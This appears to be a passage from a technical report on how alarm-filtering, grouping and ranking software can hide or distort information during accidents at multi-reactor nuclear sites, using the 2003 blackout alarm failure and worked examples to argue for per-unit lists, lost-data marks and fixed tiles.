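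Recent plans for small reactors use a similar approach. In *Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors*, Kuula, Heikkilä and Wahlström (2026) consulted experts from the nuclear industry and technology research about possible arrangements. In an emergency, the experts expected the local crew to concentrate on the immediate fault while a remote control room watched the other reactors. Such an arrangement could have reduced the work of the crew of Units 1 and 2 at Fukushima Daiichi, but only if the remote room had its own working sensors and data link, because a remote screen fed by the flooded instruments would also have been blank.

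## How alarm tools can hide or distort information across units

Even when the instruments keep working, a crew in charge of several reactors may rely on software to decide which alarms it sees first. The main argument for caution about that software has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers cannot foresee every disturbance, so some of their rules will be wrong for some events.
2. Designers build and test suppression, grouping and ranking mostly with single faults at one unit.
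3. A multi-unit accident breaks those conditions, because several faults occur together and the units share equipment, data and people.
4. Alarm tools are therefore more likely to fail in a multi-unit accident, when the crew has the most alarms and the least time to check them.

### How well the premises hold up

Designers cannot foresee every event, but an alarm rule can still work in one they did not foresee. Low pressure at the outlet of a stopped pump means little, whatever stopped the pump. In tests that Brookhaven National Laboratory ran at Halden, operators found nothing important missing in any of the 16 scenarios. But the tests all used one simulated reactor, and whether a rule is sound for one reactor can depend on its neighbour. For example, a rule that plays down a pump trip because a standby pump will take over is wrong if the standby pump draws its power from a neighbouring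 unit that has just lost power.

Song and colleagues ran their tests with one fault at a time in one simulated reactor, and the older experiments also used a single plant. A similar assumption appears in plans for small reactors. Storrick thought it very improbable that a severe accident at one IRIS unit would coincide with even a moderate fault at another. If this did happen, he thought the crew could postpone any action not needed to meet regulatory limits until more staff arrived. He made an exception for faults with a common cause or in shared equipment, but only if all the faults were moderate.

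Designers have given the problem some attention. Storrick lists several electrical disturbances that would affect every unit on a site, including the loss of the grid. *Verification of Alarm Displays for the Nuclear Power Plant* describes checks on the control room of the two-reactor HTR-PM. The engineers looked at whether the two reactors' alarms interfere when they sound together, and whether operators feel uncomfortable after swapping reactors. These checks are useful, but they don't cover which alarms software might hide.

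Separate alarm software for each unit would avoid much of this problem, but only if the units share nothing that the software's rules depend on. If the whole site loses grid power, for example, each unit's software receives the alarms of an ordinary loss of outside power, which its designers planned for. At Fukushima Daiichi, however, gas from one unit exploded in another unit's building, and two units drew seawater from the same pit. Small reactors with a common control room also share a crew and probably much of their software.

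An alarm tool that sometimes fails may still be better than none. At one plant that EPRI studied, a loss of outside power set off 195 alarms. Two such units would produce 390, and a crew reading 15 a minute would need 26 minutes to read them all. The risk that a tool will hide or distort information is therefore a good reason to add safeguards, but not to abandon alarm processing.

### One cause for two faults

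A program that looks for the fewest possible causes can attribute a separate fault at one unit to a cause that both units share. Suppose two units draw cooling water through the same intake, and seaweed partly blocks it. Five alarms for low flow and high temperature come on at each unit. At Unit 2, a valve has also closed by mistake, which raises a sixth alarm, for the valve's position. The program chooses the explanation with the lowest cost:

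cost = number of unexplained alarms + 2 × number of causes

| Explanation | Cost for both units together | Cost for Unit 2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked intake | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Closed valve at Unit 2 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Both faults | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

The program identifies only the intake fault when it analyses the alarms from both units, and only the valve fault when it analyses Unit 2's alarms alone. Both faults are real, so a good safeguard is to run both analyses and tell the crew when they disagree. The drawback is that the crew then has a second diagnosis to consider, sometimes when there is only one fault.

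The order of the alarms might help to separate the faults, but it is not always reliable. Song and colleagues cite a warning from EPRI that many alarms are time-stamped when they reach the control room, not when they occur. If the two units' data systems have different delays, the software may put their alarms in the wrong order.

People, like the program, can wrongly assume that alarms share a cause. The NRC's 2000 guidelines describe a study in which students trusted an alarm more when others around it were lit, which the researchers saw as a natural tendency to assume a common cause. A display that mixes alarms from two units could therefore encourage operators to accept a shared explanation, though a licensed crew knows much more than students judging lights on a screen.

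Software that treats each unit separately can miss a shared cause. In the NuScale control room that Flamand describes, a pump trip is only a "caution" if the standby pump takes over. If debris in a shared water supply tripped one pump at each of six units and every standby pump started, the operators would get six cautions and no alarm, although the debris might soon stop the standby pumps too.

A rule that counts similar cautions across units would catch this. If each unit normally has such a trip once a month, and the trips are independent, three or more units would trip this way within the same hour only about once in 700 years. Coincidence would therefore cause almost no false alarms, which makes the rule one of the least disruptive safeguards for a site with many identical units.

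### Ranking the alarms of a whole site

A single ranked list for the whole site can keep the more dangerous unit's alarms near the bottom. Suppose Unit 1 has a new minor turbine fault every two minutes, and each fault needs a response within ten minutes and takes two minutes to deal with. Unit 2 has a slow leak that will uncover the core in three hours. Connecting another water supply takes two hours, so operators must start within the first hour.

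If the software ranks alarms by the time left before the deadline, the turbine faults stay above the leak until the leak has less than ten minutes left. By then, the crew should have started work on the water supply an hour and 50 minutes earlier. A better ranking uses the latest time at which the work can start:

latest start = deadline − time the response takes

The deadline for the leak is one hour after it begins. A new turbine fault must be handled within eight minutes, so the leak moves to the top of the list after about 52 minutes, just in time. That is still a poor result, because the crew could have sent a field team to Unit 2 with one telephone call at the start. The ranking also ignores consequences. If the crew cannot do everything, it should accept damage to the turbine.

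A separate list for each unit solves most of this problem, because Unit 1's alarms can no longer push Unit 2's leak down. Somebody still has to compare the lists. This is easy with two units, but with twelve the supervisor needs a summary of each unit's most serious problem and the latest time to start dealing with it. Those times would be estimates, and a false level reading could make them badly wrong.

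### Rules that use the wrong plant mode

Many rules hide an alarm or change its setpoint according to the operating mode. The NRC's 2000 guidelines mention a Canadian design in which some alarm limits depend on reactor power, and a planned Korean system in which any alarm's setpoint can vary with the mode. On a site with several units, such a rule can use the mode of the wrong reactor.

Suppose Unit 1 is shut down for refuelling and Unit 2 is at full power. The low-flow alarm should come on below 90% of normal flow at full power, but only below 20% during a shutdown. A technician means to lower the setting to 20% for Unit 1 but lowers it for Unit 2 instead. If a pump at Unit 2 then slows and the flow drops to 60%, no alarm comes on. Kuula and colleagues warn that identical reactors in the same hall could make people more likely to work on the wrong one, and settings on a screen are at least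 as easy to mix up as pumps.

Filtering alarms by plant mode is also a problem for shared equipment, because the units it serves may be in different modes. A cooling pump that serves two units may be unimportant to the one in refuelling but vital to the one at power. Its alarms should follow the rules of whichever unit needs it more.

The software can guard against these errors by working out each unit's mode from that unit's own readings, such as reactor power and coolant pressure. It should show the mode beside the unit's alarms, and stop hiding alarms if the readings conflict or disappear. The crew would then get more alarms during start-up, when readings may not clearly fit any mode, and after a loss of instruments, when the crew is already busy.

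### When silence looks normal

Control room designers aim for a panel that is dark when all is well. The NRC's 2000 guidelines recommend that few or no alarms be on during normal operation at full power. This makes a new alarm easy to see, but operators also learn to take a dark panel as a sign that all is normal.

On a site with several reactors, the unit with the fewest alarms may be the one in the most danger. If software ranks six units by their number of alarms, a unit with 60 goes to the top, and a unit whose sensors have lost power goes to the bottom because it shows none. The crew of Units 1 and 2 at Fukushima Daiichi knew that their instruments were dead because the whole panel went out, but a failure that leaves the lights and screens on is harder to notice.

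During the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected parts of the United States and Canada, alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped without the operators' knowledge. The case is well documented, though it did not involve a reactor accident. *August 14th Blackout* (2004), by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, gives the times of the events.

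| Time | Event | What reached the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled | The last valid alarm |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line tripped and reconnected | A neighbouring company called at 14:32, but the operator dismissed the report |
| 14:41 | The main server failed, and its programs moved to a backup | Nothing. The computer staff received an automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup server failed | Nothing. The computer staff received another page |
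| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line tripped | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restarted the main server | Nothing. The alarm software was still frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line tripped | No alarm. The regional grid coordinator called at 15:36 about an overload |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line tripped and stayed out | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator told the computer staff about the alarm problem | |

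The alarm software had stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to the backup server and probably caused the backup to fail too. Each of the three lines touched an overgrown tree while carrying no more than its emergency rating. As each line failed, more power flowed through the others.

FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting mostly valid readings throughout this time. Operators who knew about the failure could have gone through their screens by hand, though this would have been slow. For part of the afternoon, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but many of their pens drew flat lines at the last valid value. The Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed. One operator's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14,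 but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote the entry then or later.

The company's alarm system had no alarm for its own failure. A check on the server would not have been enough, because after the restart at 15:08 the diagnostics showed every expected process running. The computer staff believed they had solved the problem and did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. A better safeguard is to send a test alarm through the whole system every minute and sound an independent warning if it fails to reach the operators' screens. That warning would have come about 50 minutes before the first of the three lines was lost.

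The regional grid coordinator's experience supports the use of alarm processing. Its computers received the signals from FirstEnergy's circuit breakers but showed them as changes in individual breakers, so an operator had to look up each breaker to find out which line had failed. The coordinator discovered the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line only that evening, when staff reviewed the log. A rule that combined the breaker signals into "line lost" could have shown the loss at once.

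NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions and failures of people and organisations, and rejects the explanation that "the alarm processor failed". The Task Force also lists poor tree trimming and a poor understanding of the power system among the causes. These are good reasons not to blame the software alone, but the blackout is still evidence that trained operators can work for almost an hour and a half without realising that their alarms have stopped, even when people outside are calling about signs of trouble.

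### Advice that competes for the same equipment

Advisory tools that each consider only one unit can make recommendations that together exceed what the site can supply. Suppose two units share an emergency generator that can supply 5 megawatts. The tool for Unit 1 recommends starting a pump that needs 3 megawatts, after checking that the generator can supply it. The tool for Unit 2 does the same for a similar pump. Each check is correct on its own, but the two pumps together need 6 megawatts. If both crews follow the advice, the generator may trip, and neither reactor would get any water.

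The same problem can occur with a fire engine or a team of electricians. To avoid it, the tools need a common register of shared equipment and staff. One tool would reserve 3 megawatts before making its recommendation, and the register would then show the other tool only 2 megawatts available. But a simple register favours whichever unit asks first, so someone with authority over both units needs to see both requests together and be able to cancel a reservation.

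The NRC's 2000 guidelines contain a simpler form of this safeguard. They recommend that alarms for shared systems appear in every control room on a site. They also recommend that when one control room is operating a shared item, every other room that could control it has a display or signal showing this. A register extends the idea from equipment already running to equipment somebody is about to use. However, the units would all rely on the same register, so a fault in it could affect the advice for all of them.

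### A summary that fixes attention on one unit

A tool may also mislead a crew with a correct diagnosis. Suppose a summary at the top of the main screen reads "Unit 1: coolant leak, 96% confidence. Other units stable." Two of the three operators turn to Unit 1. Ten minutes later, the water level at Unit 4 begins to fall slowly. The summary still describes the other units as stable because the level is above its alarm setpoint.

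The 96% figure applies only to the cause of the trouble at Unit 1. A busy operator could easily misread it as meaning that Unit 1 most needs attention, or that the other units will remain stable.

This risk seems real, because the drone operators neglected some of their aircraft and the two-person Halden crews were slow to notice a rise in power. O'Hara and colleagues also mention change blindness, the failure to see large and obvious changes, as something to measure in tests of multi-unit operation. But DPAS helped crews notice a second fault, so a tool can also broaden attention.

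Kang, Jang and Koo's *Integrated Overview Display Concept for Multi-Module SMR Supervisory Control* describes the task as balancing attention across all the reactors while responding in time to the disturbed one. A summary could support this by giving every unit its own line, with the age of its data and its most important trend. "Unit 4: level down 8 centimetres in 10 minutes" would be more useful than "stable". The summary could also remind the crew when nobody has opened a unit's screens for some time. Too many reminders would become nuisance alarms themselves, so it is also sensible to have one operator watch all the reactors, as NuScale planned.

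### A grid loss at two units

An invented example shows how grouping and ranking can combine. A storm cuts the grid connection of a site with two reactors, Units 1 and 2, and both shut down. Each reactor has one emergency generator, plus batteries that can run its instruments and a steam-driven cooling pump for four hours. The generator starts at Unit 1 but fails at Unit 2.

Electricians can supply Unit 2 through a cable from Unit 1's generator, but connecting it takes two and a half hours. They must start within an hour and a half to finish in time. Meanwhile, an oil pump for Unit 1's turbine has failed, and the crew has only minutes to prevent damage to the bearings. One minute after the grid loss, 220 alarms are active.

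| Cause of the alarms | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal effects of losing the grid | 90 | 90 |
| Failed oil pump | 10 | 0 |
| Generator failed to start | 0 | 1 |
| Effects of the generator failure | 0 | 29 |
| Total | 100 | 120 |

The generator failure sets off 29 alarms for dead electrical boards and stopped pumps. The same alarms come on for a few seconds after any grid loss, before the generators take over, so a simple rule groups them under "loss of outside power" with the 180 normal alarms from both units. This leaves 12 lines: one for the 209 grouped alarms, ten for the oil pump and one for the generator.

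The software then ranks these lines by how soon the crew must act. The grid loss comes first, followed by the oil pump alarms. The generator failure is twelfth, so it doesn't appear on the screen, which shows only ten lines. The tool has reduced the list by 95%, but the crew sees only that both units have lost the grid and Unit 1 has an additional problem, although Unit 2 is in much greater danger.

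Two safeguards would change this: a separate alarm list for each unit, and a 60-second limit on how long the software attributes dead boards to the grid loss. After that, it would raise a new alarm, "no emergency power", and group it with the other 30 alarms from the failed generator.

| Design | Lines on the display | Place of the generator failure | Alarms grouped with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list for the site, no time limit | 12 | 12th of 12 | None |
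| One list for the site, with time limit | 12 | 12th of 12 | 30 |
| One list per unit, no time limit | 11 for Unit 1, 2 for Unit 2 | 2nd of 2 | None |
| One list per unit, with time limit | 11 for Unit 1, 2 for Unit 2 | 2nd of 2 | 30 |

The time limit corrects the grouping but leaves the generator failure off the first screen. Separate lists show the failure, but only as a single alarm that doesn't indicate how much equipment has lost power. The crew needs both safeguards, which together add only one line to the display. Writing all the time limits would be a larger burden than the extra line.

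Operators seem to value alarms that warn them when an automatic safety system does not start as expected. The alarm system in Roth and O'Hara's 1998 study did this, and according to the NRC's 2000 guidelines, the operators repeatedly called it a particular strength because they most needed help when something unusual happened.

Even without safeguards, the crew might well find the failed generator in time. Storrick's draft procedure for a reactor trip includes a check that the electrical boards have power, and a crew that promptly followed a similar procedure for Unit 2 would discover the problem within minutes. But a small crew might deal with Unit 1 first because the display shows nothing urgent at Unit 2. That delay would matter only if it used up most of the hour and a half.

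### What researchers have demonstrated

No one appears to have published a test of a tool that filters, groups or ranks alarms during a simulated accident at several reactors. The checks on the HTR-PM provide the closest evidence on alarms, and the six-reactor experiment provides the closest evidence on crews. O'Hara and colleagues noted in 2012 that nobody had yet shown a single crew successfully operating several commercial reactors. The table separates the evidence for each problem from inferences about alarm tools on a nuclear site.

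| Problem | What is known | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Silence looks normal | It happened in a power grid control room in 2003 | Operators of several reactors would be misled in the same way |
| One cause hides two faults | Song and colleagues acknowledge that their program cannot tell one fault from several | Combining the alarms of several units makes the error more common |
| The worse unit is low on the list | Operators in a busy event may have no time to look at waiting messages | A ranking for the whole site would put the wrong unit there |
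| A rule uses the wrong mode | Many rules depend on the mode | Somebody would confuse the modes of two units, and the crew would not notice |
| Advice competes for equipment | Units at Fukushima Daiichi needed the same water and fire engines | Separate tools would recommend conflicting uses |
| A summary narrows attention | People who control several vehicles neglect some of them | A confident summary makes the neglect worse |

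The evidence about silence is the strongest because it comes from a real emergency with professional operators. The evidence about summaries is probably the weakest because the DPAS result conflicts with it. Researchers could test all six problems in a simulator with several reactors. They could run the grid-loss example with and without the safeguards and measure how long crews take to send electricians to Unit 2.

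### What the safeguards cost

There is good support for showing the most important alarms on fixed-position displays. The NRC's 2000 guidelines suggest these displays for alarms that need a quick response, the main alarms used to diagnose an upset, and those that give an overview of the plant. They cite a 1988 study in which experienced operators tried a Japanese control room with alarms on computer screens. The screens were adequate when there were few alarms, but made problems harder to identify in an accident, so the designers added a conventional alarm display. In a 1985 survey of plants with both kinds of display, operators also preferred the conventional one during upsets.

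The main drawback of tiles is the space they take up. Thirty tiles for each of twelve reactors would make 360, more than the 254 windows on the panel that Roth and O'Hara studied. In the Halden tests, some operators had trouble finding new alarms when every alarm had its own tile. Designers therefore have to limit the number of tiles. Using one tile per reactor for each of the three safety functions that NuScale monitors would take only 36. Operators could see at a glance which reactor had a problem, but would have to look elsewhere for the cause.

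Even a fixed tile is misleading if it goes dark when its sensor fails. A vital tile should therefore have a third state, such as a striped pattern, for missing or outdated data. It must also show some light when everything is normal, so that darkness means the tile itself has failed. This means giving up the dark panel for these few tiles. The mark for lost data also needs its own power supply and must not depend on the software it checks. Marking every lost sensor separately could create another alarm flood, so one mark for each system is better.

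Separate alarm lists for each unit make it harder to neglect a unit, but give operators more places to look. The refinery that O'Hara and colleagues visited combined its units' alarms but kept their other displays separate. This worked because critical alarms were rare there. In a nuclear emergency, a reasonable compromise is one large screen with a column for each unit and another for shared equipment, although with twelve units each column might have room for only a few lines.

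If designers do combine alarms from several units, the NRC's guidelines for shared alarms are useful. A shared alarm should flash again whenever another of its inputs becomes abnormal, even if an operator has already acknowledged it. "Loss of outside power" would then flash a second time if Unit 2 lost outside power after Unit 1, which is a nuisance but less serious than operators missing the second unit. The NRC also advises against combining conditions that require different actions if the operator cannot readily tell which one has occurred. This would rule out grouping a unit that has emergency power with one that has none.

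Keeping suppressed alarms available on request is easy, but it gives a busy crew little protection. If six units each had 100 suppressed alarms, an operator reading 15 a minute would need 40 minutes to read them all. The technical support staff outside the control room are better placed to do this once they arrive, but until then the crew depends on what the main display shows by default.

For a site that cannot afford everything at once, the best first steps are to mark lost data and display a few vital tiles for each unit. These remain useful even when the software's diagnosis of the accident is wrong, because they don't depend on it. Separate lists and time limits should come before any tool that ranks alarms for the whole site, because without them a better ranking may only organise inaccurate information more neatly.
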